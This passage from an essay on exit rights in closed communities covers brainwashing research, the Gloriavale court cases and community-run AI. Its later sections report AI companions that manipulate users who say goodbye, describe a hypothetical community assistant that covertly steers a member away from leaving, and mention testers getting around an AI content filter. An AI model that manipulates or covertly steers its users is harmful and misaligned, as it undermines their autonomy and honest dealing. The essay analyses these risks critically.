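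Dick Anthony, a psychologist and one of his main critics, objected that this theory could not be tested, because Zablocki had no way to tell an involuntary commitment from a voluntary one. Zablocki replied that emotional costs are hard to put in dollars, but that measuring a change in them is no harder than measuring a change in someone's racial prejudice. This is a fair answer about measurement, but it doesn't tell us what a high price means. Suppose three people joined Barrow as adults, and each would now want $100,000 to leave:

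| Part of the price | Nora | Paul | Judith |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they enjoy in Barrow | 80,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Property and work they would lose | 10,000 | 80,000 | 10,000 |
| Dread of leaving | 10,000 | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Only Judith fits the popular idea of brainwashing. Nora likes her life and would want a great deal of money to leave it, as most happily married people would to leave their marriages. Paul could leave if someone found him a job and a flat. If we know only that a member's price for leaving has risen from $10,000 to $100,000, we can't tell which of these situations the member is in.

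We might learn more by seeing what lowers the price at which a member would leave. If Judith spent a month with her sister in the city, found that nothing terrible happened, and would then leave for $20,000, dread had been keeping her in. A month away would probably not change Nora's price. But a member who dreads leaving is unlikely to agree to a month away, and someone who has never considered leaving may not be able to name a meaningful price.

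### Most recruits went home

The best-known evidence against brainwashing comes from *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), a study of the Unification Church by Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics. The church is a Korean movement whose members outsiders called Moonies, and newspapers often claimed that its weekend workshops brainwashed ordinary young people. According to British Religion in Numbers, Barker gave questionnaires to British members and to people who attended or applied for workshops in the London area.

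The workshops put pressure on people. According to a review in The Spectator (1984), hosts never left a guest alone and showered her with flattery. One told Barker that she had a beautiful nose. But only 10% of those who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and only 4% were full-time members two years later, which means about 60% of those who joined were no longer full-time members by then.

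Accounts of her figures vary. According to a passage quoted in Wikipedia's article on *The Making of a Moonie*, fewer than 25% joined for more than a week, and 5% were still full-time members after one year. By the same account, fewer than one in 200 of those who ever visited a Moonie centre were in the movement two years later. On either set of figures, the workshops failed to recruit most of those who attended.

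Some critics of Barker replied that 4% is a lot. Only about 1% of the people at one of Billy Graham's evangelical rallies came forward, and they went home to their families and jobs afterwards, whereas the 4% devoted themselves to the church full-time. The comparison suggests that the workshops were effective by the standards of religious recruitment, but not that anyone was powerless to resist them. It is also uneven, because a weekend guest has usually shown more interest than someone at a rally.

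The psychiatrist Marc Galanter tested guests at a 21-day series of Unification Church workshops. In *Psychological induction into the large-group*, he reported that 71% dropped out after the first two days and 9% eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who dropped out late, although the two groups felt much the same about the church and its creed. This suggests that outside ties affect whether people join, even when they find the teaching attractive. It also suggests why a group might try to cut those ties, although the ties Galanter measured were already weak before the church could affect them.

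Barker's figures are strong evidence against the idea that a group can capture almost any adult in a weekend. They are weaker evidence against Zablocki, who was asking about committed members. The 60 who left had spent more than a week inside, and most presumably came to want to go. But as with the Amish, we can't tell from the number who stayed whether the life suited them or leaving had come to feel harder.

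The adults in these studies also had somewhere to return to. Religion Watch's *Steeper costs in exiting new religious movements for second-generation* (2016) describes interviews by Nicole Shoenberger and Chris Grayburn with people born into such movements. The interviewees found it much harder to leave and build new lives than people who had joined, and many put off leaving because it meant breaking with their parents.

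### Liking what cannot be changed

Social psychologists have tested the narrower idea that closing an exit can by itself make people think better of where they are. *Restricted Emigration, System Inescapability, and Defense of the Status Quo* (Laurin, Shepherd and Kay, 2010) reports three experiments and concludes that people who read that their country was hard to leave defended it more strongly, even on subjects unrelated to emigration, such as relations between men and women.

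The Association for Psychological Science's *People Who Cannot Escape a System* describes an experiment with 28 Canadian women. Half read that moving out of Canada would become harder in the coming years, and half read that it would become easier. All of them then read that men in Canada earned more than women. The women who had read that leaving would become harder were less likely to blame the gap on Canadian society and more likely to attribute it to innate differences between the sexes. Laurin explained that "when you're stuck with something, one tendency is to make peace with it".

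This resembles the fable of the fox and the grapes, but with only 14 women in each group, the evidence is weak. In a simple comparison of two groups that small, a difference must be nearly 0.8 standard deviations to be statistically significant, which is large for the effect of reading one paragraph. If the true effect is much smaller, most experiments of this size won't produce a significant result, and those that do will overestimate the effect. The result would be more convincing if other researchers repeated it with several hundred people.

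People don't always accept restrictions, and sometimes a ban makes them want the forbidden thing more. Laurin, Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons proposed in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012) that how people respond depends on how final the restriction is. Participants read that lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Some also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the change would definitely happen. Others read that it would probably happen but that officials might still vote it down. Compared with people who had read nothing about a decision, those who thought the change was certain supported it more, and those who thought there was a small chance it would be voted down supported it less. A second experiment, about using a mobile phone while driving, showed a similar pattern.

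If this holds for communities, leaders who make leaving impossible may have more contented members than leaders who allow a slim chance of it. It also fits Elster's view that people adapt to what they must accept rather than to what they know they may refuse. But very few communities in a liberal state can make leaving impossible. A member who is formally free to leave is more like the people who thought the speed limit might still change, so she would probably resent the rules unless something else convinced her that leaving was hopeless.

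Laurin later looked for the same effect outside the laboratory, in three field studies reported in *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018). In each, people became more favourable to a change soon after it took effect. The changes were a ban on plastic water bottles in San Francisco, new limits on smoking in Ontario, and Donald Trump's first inauguration. Everyone had known these changes were coming, so new information probably didn't cause the shift in attitude. The studies support the general idea that people rationalise what has become real, although none of the three changes took away an option to leave.

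*Decisions and Revisions* (2002), by Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert, describes an experiment in which photography students chose one of their own prints to keep. Students who were allowed to swap their print later liked it less than students who were not. Students asked to predict the effect had thought that being able to swap would make no difference. In a further experiment, most participants wanted the chance to change their minds, even though having it seemed to interfere with people's usual tendency to grow fonder of what they have chosen.

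A monk could cite this experiment in favour of permanent vows, since he chose his life, gave up the right to reconsider, and may be happier for it. But the experiment also suggests why outsiders should be careful about treating his happiness as evidence that the life is good, since the students who couldn't exchange their photographs had no better ones than the others. The experiment applies best to adults who choose a community and then bind themselves to it, and less well to someone like Leah, who grew up in Barrow and never had an alternative to choose from.

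### From an afternoon to thirty years

Even if one paragraph can move opinion a little, thirty years in a closed community won't necessarily move it enormously. The effect could build up over time, but it could also reach its limit quickly or wear off, as the pain of most restrictions does. The experiments measured people's opinions soon after they had read something, so the results don't show which of these happens.

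They also measured opinions, not the wish to leave. Suppose average support for a community's rules rises from 5.0 to 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Everyone may have moved up by half a point without changing their mind about staying, or one person in six may have moved up by three points and given up a plan to leave. The average is the same in both cases, but the difference between them is crucial for an exit right.

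The women in the Canadian experiment only read about a restriction, then went home to people who had no stake in whether they approved of Canada. A member of a closed community hears the same view from her husband, her friends and her employer, and she may lose all of them if she disagrees. No ethics board would let researchers reproduce those conditions for a month, let alone for decades.

The experiments show that a mechanism like the fox's may well exist in adults, but they don't show how many members' contentment it explains. For evidence on real communities, we have to rely on less controlled sources, such as the testimony of people who lived in them.

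### Gloriavale

Gloriavale is a Christian community of about 600 people in an isolated part of New Zealand's South Island. Members hold everything in common and have little contact with outsiders. The leader, called the Overseeing Shepherd, answers only to God, and members owe him obedience in their work as well as their faith. Former members have taken the leaders to court over unpaid work, so a judge has had to decide how to regard people who worked willingly after growing up in a community that taught them to.

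The first case concerned three men who had worked at Gloriavale since they were six. Government labour inspectors had looked into the community twice and decided both times that nobody there was an employee. In 2021 the inspectors noted that most residents they spoke to were happy, had willingly signed the community's documents and had chosen a communal life, as Christina Inglis, chief judge of the Employment Court, recounted in *Courage v Attorney-General* (2022).

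Inglis ruled for the men. She accepted that they had learned to submit to the leaders without question and had little control over what they did or even thought. According to RNZ (2024), she found that the work they did between the ages of 6 and 14 could not be called chores, because it was commercial, went on for years and was sometimes dangerous.

The second case is more relevant to contented adults. It concerned six women who were born in the community and left between 2017 and 2021. They had started helping with the work as small children and joined the women's work teams full-time at about 15. In a typical week in 2018, the women in the kitchen produced more than 11,000 meals, and those in the laundry washed at least 17,000 items. They received no wages. The leaders argued that the women were volunteers who worked out of religious commitment.

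Under New Zealand law, a person is a volunteer only if she neither expects nor receives a reward, and judges must look at the real nature of a working relationship, whatever the parties call it. In *Pilgrim v Attorney-General*, Inglis (2023) accepted that the women's apparent willingness was relevant. They had not complained at the time, seemed to work gladly, and did not expect money. But she also asked how they had come to be willing.

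Howard Temple, Gloriavale's Overseeing Shepherd, accepted in court that the community educated children so that they were not equipped for the outside world, and that keeping them apart from it was part of a strategy to keep them in the community. He also accepted that another leader had taught that people who left would go to hell. Temple, who had joined at 30, agreed that his choice to live there differed from that of young people born there, who had no experience of life outside.

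Members could also be ignorant of what happened inside the community, and so unable to weigh it when deciding whether to leave. Gloriavale's founder, Hopeful Christian, went to prison for sex offences against young women in the community, then returned and led it until he died in 2018. Inglis noted that this history, and the details of the offences, surprised various residents who gave evidence.

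The leaders also made members afraid to disagree. A member who kept disagreeing with the church was "out of unity". Others might avoid her, and the leaders could eventually make her leave. When Zion Pilgrim, a leader, began to question the community's interpretation of the Bible, the other leaders berated him for over two hours in front of his wife and one of his children. They told him to come back as a nobody or leave, and the family left.

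Gloriavale's leaders therefore threatened members with expulsion. A woman who refused her work would lose her family and friends and enter a world she had learned to fear, so the leaders did not have to lock anyone in. They used leaving as a punishment, though theorists usually think of it as a member's protection against her leaders.

Virginia Courage, one of the six, had worked on the teams for 20 years. She described signing the community's lifelong commitment as a "risk assessment" rather than a choice. If she signed, she could stay with her family and go to heaven, and if she didn't, she would lose everyone she knew. She sounds more like Ruth, who stays in Barrow for her children, than like someone who has stopped wanting anything else.

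Rapture Standtrue, who still lived at Gloriavale when she gave evidence for the leaders, sounded more like Leah. She said she had been looking forward to joining a team and was happy to do it. When counsel asked whether she had ever thought she could say she wanted to do something else, she said she had "never really thought about it". She had already decided to do willingly whatever anyone asked of her.

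Dr Norris, a court-appointed expert, said the "million dollar question" was how to tell whether a woman in such a community is exercising her own judgment or is under undue influence. She thought it wrong to assume that women who say they are happy have made no choice. She found it harder to be sure about people who were born into the community and did not know what else they could do, or did not feel free to do it.

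Inglis placed choices on a spectrum from free to forced and found that the six women had been close to the end with little or no real choice. They did the work because the leaders told them to, because they had learned from birth to accept it, and because they knew what would happen if they refused.

Inglis also relied on the leaders' own records, which showed that 17 boys but only 4 girls had left aged 15 to 17. She thought this supported the women's evidence that they had felt trapped. It could also mean that girls were happier, or that the leaders were quicker to send boys away, as FLDS leaders did. But Temple acknowledged that young women faced obstacles to leaving, which makes Inglis's reading more plausible.

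All six women had left by the time they sued, so they were not a random sample of Gloriavale's women. Inglis thought their bad experiences had probably coloured some of their memories of working conditions, and that current residents' happier experiences had coloured their memories too. The case is good evidence that people can work willingly while having very little choice, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining women would leave if they had somewhere to go.

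### Why willingness did not decide the case

Inglis found that the women were rewarded for their work with food, clothing, shelter, religious guidance and permission to stay with their families, so they were not volunteers. The leaders' tight control over their work also pointed towards employment. She did not need to find that the women's choices were unfree, and she added that even a free decision to work for the good of the community would not have settled the matter. Some workers sincerely agree that they should not be paid, but a law that protects workers would be of little use if their agreement cancelled it.

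Inglis could therefore look at who wrote the roster and who provided the food, without deciding whether the women's wishes were their own. The Texas courts in the FLDS case could also avoid that question.

Her approach also leaves contented members alone. Under New Zealand law, the court can declare someone an employee only if that person applies or agrees in writing to someone else applying for them. The ruling did not order anyone to leave, and Inglis pointed out that members who received wages could still give them to the common fund, much as some Gloriavale men already did with their share of business profits.

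The leaders appealed, and at a hearing in October 2025 their lawyer, Philip Skelton, argued that neither side had intended a court to rule on their arrangements, according to RNZ (2025). He also disputed that vulnerability or lack of choice could make someone an employee. Gloriavale Leavers' *Gloriavale hierarchy fronts up to the Court of Appeal* reports his point that many employees have plenty of bargaining power and many independent contractors have very little. He is right that vulnerability doesn't make someone an employee, but Inglis used the women's lack of choice mainly to answer the claim that they had volunteered, and she had other grounds for finding that they were employed.

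The appeal was still pending in June 2026, according to *Gloriavale wage arrears claims survive as Labour Inspector loses on timing* (Jalipa, 2026). Meanwhile, others have acted on the Employment Court's findings. *Gloriavale leavers seek $40 million in landmark slavery claims* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that 61 former members filed claims in August alleging child labour, servitude and unpaid wages. In September, the Charities Registration Board removed the community's trust from the charities register, drawing heavily on the Employment Court cases. *Gloriavale's Christian Church Community Trust loses charity status* (Otago Daily Times) reports that the board accepted that the current trustees had worked hard to change things, and stressed that it was regulating the trust and not the community's way of life.

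## AI systems run by the community

Gloriavale's leaders used a remote site, their own school and long meetings with doubters to keep members from leaving, though some still left. AI could do much of this work more cheaply. A community-run AI is a system that a community's leaders set up for its members by choosing its instructions, filters or training. It might be a chatbot that answers questions about scripture, a tutor that never mentions evolution, or a filter that reads teenagers' messages and alerts their parents.

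In a 2025 essay, *Christian Homeschoolers in the Year 3000*, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that AI could let closed communities keep their beliefs unchanged for centuries. He isn't confident that this will happen, but he thinks many people he knows are too optimistic about it. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Parents have always disliked seeing their children take up different values, but could do little about it. Children grow up and meet the wider world, and the old people who set the rules die.
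2. AI will make the outside world more manipulative. At present only the very rich are worth a skilled con artist's time. Once AI labour is cheap, it will pay to study everyone's weaknesses.
3. AI will also make isolation cheap, by supplying tutors, stories, filters and monitoring that suit the community's beliefs.
4. If AI does most of the work and people share the wealth, families will lose no income by staying apart.
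5. If people live for centuries, the elders who set the rules will never have to hand over to a younger generation.
6. Many people would rather keep a belief at the core of their identity than believe whatever they would believe if they were wiser and better informed.
7. So some communities will shut themselves off and may stay that way indefinitely.

Isolating a community is hard work today because parents have to vet every book and film, find a curriculum for each subject and live near enough like-minded families. A small community also has few talented writers, so its novels are usually duller than the ones outside. Shlegeris expects AI to write such a community ten thousand novels as gripping as secular bestsellers. He imagines a pastor who asks an AI how the technology will affect his congregation. It tells him that his people will lose their faith unless they use AI to defend it, and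 then designs filters, monitoring and a youth curriculum to protect children against doubt. Nobody uses force, and the pastor may sincerely believe that he is saving souls.

Shlegeris makes four assumptions to see what could still go wrong if the more familiar dangers of AI did not arise:

- AI systems do not seize power, and they broadly do what people want.
- No company head or president uses AI to take control of everyone else.
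- Governments share the wealth that AI produces, so that people can live without working.
- No government decides how far AI systems must show people other views or may shield them from such views.

Any of these could turn out to be false, and the further prediction that people will live for centuries is very speculative. But much of the argument applies even to a community that lasts only one generation, because elders don't need to live forever to shape a child.

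Shared wealth would also make leaving easier, which the essay doesn't discuss. A public income would pay for a flat in the next town, so many more people could realistically leave. Paul, who would leave Barrow if someone found him work and a home, could go. But if nobody needed a job, parents in a strict community would lose one reason to let a son study. They may allow it now because they know he might otherwise be poor, even though what he learns might make him want to leave.

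If the claim about manipulation is right, fear of leaving can be reasonable. Miriam stays in Barrow because its leaders falsely told her that outsiders would kill her. If they had instead truthfully told her that chatbots outside would learn her weaknesses and use them to take her money, staying would be a sensible choice between bad options, as it is for Ruth, who stays for her children. Making the outside safer would then help Miriam more than telling her that her fears were silly.

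### Answering doubts before they grow

An assistant that Leah had used since childhood would remember everything she had told it and be available at any hour, whereas Barrow's teachers have many pupils and go home in the evening. Suppose she asks it one night how nurses train at the hospital in town. She wouldn't call this a doubt, and no teacher would hear of it. If Barrow's leaders had instructed the assistant to keep members in the community, it could tell her that the training is long, mention a woman from Barrow who found the town lonely, and suggest she visit a sick neighbour. Over the next month it could recommend more stories about nurses who stayed close to home.

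Everything the assistant told her could be true, and nobody would have forbidden anything. She would find the influence hard to notice because each step is small and she has never used an assistant that would have answered differently. By Colburn's test, the influence is covert if it works only while she doesn't know about it. She might be content to learn that Barrow's assistant recommends Barrow's books, but she would probably feel differently if she learned that it had chosen that month's stories because she had asked about nursing.

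Leaders could also use such early signs to improve members' lives. If six women wanted to train as nurses and allowed the assistant to tell the elders, the elders could open a clinic. In Hirschman's terms, members would have used voice before anyone had to leave.

The elders' choice may depend partly on cost. In the earlier example, Ashby could stop its losses from departures by spending 200,000 a year on decent treatment. Suppose an assistant costs 50 a year for each of its 1,000 members and cuts departures from 50 to Barrow's level of 2. Ashby would then pay 50,000 for the assistant and lose 20,000 in work, a total of 70,000 a year. Leaders who cared only about money would buy the assistant and go on treating people badly.

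In the future Shlegeris describes, members' work might be worth very little, so leaders of this kind would have less reason to treat members well or to keep them. But many elders want to keep members mainly for the sake of their souls, and cheap labour would not change that.

### Would members meet an honest assistant?

In an online debate about the essay, one critic doubted that communities could stay closed in this way. Shlegeris assumes that nobody has seized power and that people can choose their AI systems. The critic thought that nobody would sell a chatbot that stopped its user from ever talking to an honest one, so most members would eventually meet an honest assistant, out of curiosity or by accident. If it judged that a member was in a bad situation, it could persuade her to keep in touch until they had talked everything through. The critic wasn't very confident of this, and thought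 it depended on how far a community could legally go in cutting a person off.

Whether "sooner or later" comes within a lifetime depends on how well the filters work. If a member has the same chance *p* of meeting an honest assistant each year, her chance of having met one after *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ:

| Chance of meeting one in a given year | Within 50 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
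| 5% | 92% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 63% |

A leaky filter would fail within an ordinary lifetime, while a very good one would protect most members for as long as they lived. Very long lives would therefore help the critic as well as the elders, because the filter would have to keep working for a thousand years. (The chances might not stay the same from year to year, of course, since a community could improve its filters.)

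Access to an honest assistant is also not enough to change someone's mind. Shlegeris replied that most believers would probably choose a chatbot that wouldn't make them lose their faith over one that would, and that someone would sell them one. He also saw no structural difference between an honest chatbot and a dishonest one that tries to take all your property. He thinks that in a world full of manipulative AI, it will be reasonable to have your own AI watch over your and your children's conversations with any other AI.

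The same software could protect Leah from fraud or from doubt, but the two kinds of protection differ in what she can be told without undermining them. An assistant that protects her from fraud can explain why it ended a conversation, for instance because the seller did not own the house, and the explanation helps her spot the next fraud. An assistant that protects her from doubt may have to withhold the argument that made it end the conversation, because she might find it convincing.

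An adult could still choose this protection openly. Tom, who came back to Barrow after three years in the city, might want an assistant that steers him away from arguments against his faith, much as a monk takes vows to make it harder to change his mind. If parents install the same assistant for their four-year-old daughter, they make that choice without asking her.

If she chooses between the two assistants at eighteen, one of them will already have helped form the opinions she bases her choice on. Shlegeris's reply makes it plausible that she would keep the one she knows, but keeping it wouldn't necessarily mean that she consents to what it has done.

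Others hoped that the rules AI developers write for their models would stop a community from using the models in this way. Shlegeris thought imposing one policy on everyone's AI would be illiberal, and pointed out that America already lets parents homeschool their children.

### Why a community might want its own AI

An assistant from a large company has opinions built into it too. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that the usual training methods suit a hypothetical average user. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train the model on the combined results. If 60% prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, the model learns to be direct and serves the minority less well. Most of the people who supply these judgments are English-speaking, Western and educated, so a devout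 farmer who asks about marriage may get an answer that reflects the views of people very unlike him.

Gârbacea concludes that models should learn what each individual prefers, within safety limits that apply to everyone. She accepts that this could trap people in filter bubbles, lock in their values and make them easier to manipulate, but thinks developers can manage these risks. Her argument partly supports a community that wants its own assistant, since a model trained on the national average opinion doesn't reflect Barrow's views. But a model trained on the average opinion in Barrow would fail its dissenters in the same way.

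The political scientist Allison Stanger argues for local control in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 2026). She objects that the same few firms train the models, own the machines and write the rules. A user who has spent months teaching one firm's system about herself can't take that history to a competitor.

Stanger's alternative is a network of small systems called Kami. The idea comes from Taiwan's first digital minister, Audrey Tang, and the Oxford researcher Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green. Each Kami serves one community for a stated purpose, has limited computing power and reach, and shuts down on a set date unless the community renews it.

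In Stanger's example, a county historical society runs a Kami that draws on a century of local records. A woman tracing her grandmother's farm asks it questions at the library, and each answer cites the box and folder that holds the source. If she finds a photograph with the wrong date, her correction goes into the archive. Stanger would start with public libraries, but also suggests union branches, tribal nations and congregations as hosts.

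A system like this could greatly benefit a minority community. A tribal nation might want an assistant that knows its language and doesn't treat its ceremonies as folklore. Some strict parents who would never allow an ordinary chatbot at home might accept a tutor that their rabbi or pastor had approved. If the tutor taught their son English and arithmetic well, he would be better able to earn a living outside the community, whatever else it left out. Community-run AI could therefore make exit more realistic for children whose schools teach them little, even if it also made them less likely to want to leave.

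Some of Stanger's conditions would make a Kami a poor tool for shaping members. She wants operators to be able to prove what their machines run without being able to read what users do on them. Barrow's elders would then be unable to find out that Leah had asked about nursing, though they could still instruct the assistant to discourage her. Citations would let Leah check what the assistant told her, if she could get the sources.

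Stanger also wants people to be able to take their history with them to another provider, and compares a person who can't leave to a subject rather than a citizen. But a right to switch assistants, like a right to leave a community, does little for someone who has learned not to want to use it. Making a Kami accountable to its community doesn't protect Leah either if Barrow's elders sit on the board. By the renewal date, most voters may have grown up with the assistant and see no reason to replace it.

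### How persuasive AI is, and how long the effect lasts

Shlegeris's argument depends partly on how much AI can change or preserve what people believe. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 AI models and rated the statement again. The researchers told the models to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues, and compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation.

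The most effective instruction was to give people plenty of facts and evidence. Models that followed it moved opinion by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

Tailoring the arguments to the individual added only 0.43 points on average, and no more than 1 point in any test. This is evidence against the idea that personalization makes influence powerful. But the models had only each person's starting opinion and, in some tests, a few facts such as age and party, which is far less than an assistant could record over a childhood.

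A second set of experiments compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who were paid for about eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Among people who had at first opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

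AI's advantage seems to have come from writing more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. People also could hardly tell when their partner was wrong. The correlation between the share of false claims in a conversation and people's sense that their partner had made things up was 0.05.

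These results support Shlegeris's claim that outside AI could be dangerous. They also suggest that a community's assistant could mislead its members without their noticing, especially if they had nowhere else to check.

But most of the effect faded. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When researchers contacted participants in the contest with debaters again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI had also persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers had, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

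A single conversation with an honest assistant would therefore probably do little to change a lifelong member's mind. The critic's reply works only if she keeps talking to the assistant, which her elders would try to prevent.

The community's own assistant, by contrast, could talk to her every day. If each conversation moves her opinion by *a* points, and a share *k* of any shift survives until the next conversation, the total shift just after each conversation settles at *a* / (1 − *k*). If *a* is 12 points and 40% of a shift survives a month, the total with monthly conversations settles at 12 / 0.6, or 20 points. Losing 60% in a month is roughly the same as losing 20% each week, so with weekly conversations the total would settle at 12 / 0.2, or 60 points.

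Nobody has shown that the effects add up like this, and there must be a limit, because someone who already agrees can't move much further. Hackenburg and his co-authors call for research on whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. The calculation shows only that a quickly fading effect could still matter a great deal if the influence never stops.

The participants also went back to families, friends and newspapers that disagreed with one another, which may be partly why the effects faded. Leah would go back to people who agreed with the assistant. Barrow's assistant would also have an easier task, since it would only need to preserve her views rather than change them, and none of these experiments measured that.

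### Saying goodbye to a chatbot

Some companies already have a commercial reason to keep people from leaving a conversation. Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends or partners, and many earn money from advertising and subscriptions. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied what six popular apps did when a user said goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said something like "I think I'll log off now".

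In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, and the share ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some chatbots complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others begged, or described grabbing the user by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, which was designed for mental health, gave no manipulative replies. So this behaviour isn't inevitable and seems to depend on what the makers want.

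The researchers then tested these replies on 1,161 American adults, who chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 more messages. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. They stayed because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves. Of those who wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters said again that they wanted to leave.

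In a further experiment, people who read the begging or grabbing replies were more inclined to stop using the app, while those who read the "one more thing" reply were not. A community's assistant that pleaded with members to stay might drive some of them away. One that always had something interesting to add might be better at keeping them, although people rated the "one more thing" reply as more manipulative than an ordinary farewell.

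Leaving a community is very different from what this experiment tested. The researchers stopped watching after ten minutes, and the participants had nothing to lose by closing the window. Barrow's assistant would also have little reason to keep Leah talking at midnight, because its purpose would be to stop her from wanting another life, and letting her sleep might serve that purpose just as well.

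### Studies that lasted longer

The best evidence about closed communities would come from people who had used one assistant for years. Some studies come closer to this than a single conversation does:

- Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some of the models remembered earlier conversations, some had a summary of the user's answers to a questionnaire, and the rest knew nothing about the user. How close people felt to the AI depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, though personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information.
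- *Talk2AI* (2026) is a collection of data on 770 Italian adults who discussed one topic, such as climate change, with an AI model in four weekly rounds.
- *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. Because people in those experiments chose straight away, the researchers also ran a month-long study of daily use with OpenAI.
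- *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that changes in moral judgment were still present after about two weeks, but only 47 people took part in the follow-up.
- *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and heard from 439 of them again about a year later.

| Study | Contact with AI | Last measurement |
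|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | One chat of 5 or 15 minutes | Up to 10 minutes after the goodbye |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Five daily sessions | Day 5 |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | Brief conversations | 14 to 16 days |
| *Talk2AI* | Four weekly conversations | Fourth week |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Short political conversations | One month |
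| *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* | Daily use | One month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Short political conversations | Five to ten months |
| *Living with AI Companions* | Ordinary use of an app | About a year |

The year-long study measured wellbeing rather than beliefs. It found that people who kept relying on AI companions tended to have lower wellbeing, apparently because they spent less time with other people. The researchers did not assign anyone to use the app, so unhappy people may have been more likely to keep using it. Of the 439 people who answered again, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether, so at least some people can leave such an app.

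If companions do replace human company, elders should be wary even of their own assistant. An assistant that took the place of Leah's sister or the Sunday singing could weaken some of her best reasons to stay.

None of these studies followed people for much more than a year or looked at people whose leaders had chosen their AI assistant. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so nobody has yet grown up with this kind of AI.

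### Kosher phones and church chatbots

Some communities have started to build or restrict AI, and most of the documented cases concern strictly Orthodox Jews. In 2023, rabbis of the Skver Hasidic movement banned AI because, they said, chatbots amounted to unfiltered internet, according to i24news' *Check out Kosher.Chat, ChatGPT's Jewish-themed competitor*. Within days, Moishy Goldstein, a Hasidic rabbi in Brooklyn, launched Kosher.Chat, a chatbot meant to give answers that suited Orthodox Jews. He told The Jerusalem Post that a friend had suggested it as a way to meet the rabbis' concerns. But members can't tell from a label like "kosher" who set a chatbot's rules. It is unclear whether rabbis oversee such models or what standard the models have to meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Utterly forbidden or a glowing husk?*.

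*Does the Orthodox ChatGPT think women can be rabbis?*, an article in The Forward, describes a reporter's test of another such chatbot, FrumGPT. The reporter found that it took a hardline traditional view but was compassionate towards people it disagreed with. It also did not mention that Chaim Walder, a famous Haredi (strictly Orthodox) author, was at the centre of a child sexual abuse scandal. The reporter couldn't tell whether it lacked information about the scandal or was leaving it out. Either way, a parent who relied on it would not have known about the scandal, like the Gloriavale residents who learned about their founder's crimes in court.

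Christian versions seem aimed at people who are free to look elsewhere. The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025) describes Magisterium AI, whose only sources are 27,000 documents connected to the Catholic Church. According to Eurasia Review, the makers of LOGOS, an Orthodox Christian assistant, said that it offers support based on Church teaching and was never meant to replace spiritual guidance. A Catholic who asks a Catholic chatbot about purgatory knows what kind of answer to expect, and she can ask ChatGPT the same question afterwards.

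Blocking other assistants matters more for an exit right. Let's Talk Tech's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a newsletter for Orthodox Jewish educators, lists phones that block AI chatbots under community supervision, and advises yeshivas to block the phone numbers people can call to reach a chatbot. The newsletter accepts that adults use AI for particular tasks at work. Its greater concerns are people with no other internet access, for whom a chatbot becomes their "window to the world", and teenagers who treat it as an authority. These concerns are sensible, but they apply at least as much to a chatbot the community runs, if it is the only one a teenager can use.

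The case closest to what Shlegeris describes is in Israel, where a filtering company tries to control what ordinary AI models tell Haredi users. Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, reports that the company inserts its instructions into the AI itself. The Israeli news organisation Shomrim tested the filter at a computer centre in Bnei Brak and got around it within minutes. When the tester posed as a yeshiva student attracted to men, the AI warned about conversion therapy and gave advice on finding support groups. In a conversation about God, it described theologies that deny God's existence.

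The model was not always neutral, though. When the supposed student asked whether to join the army against his rabbis' wishes, its answer was that Jewish law clearly required him to enlist. Haredi rabbis dispute this, and they could fairly complain that the AI was replacing their authority with its own. Binyamin Chuta, a Haredi rabbi, had a different complaint. He told Spiriton that AI lists every opinion on a religious question and people then follow the easiest one.

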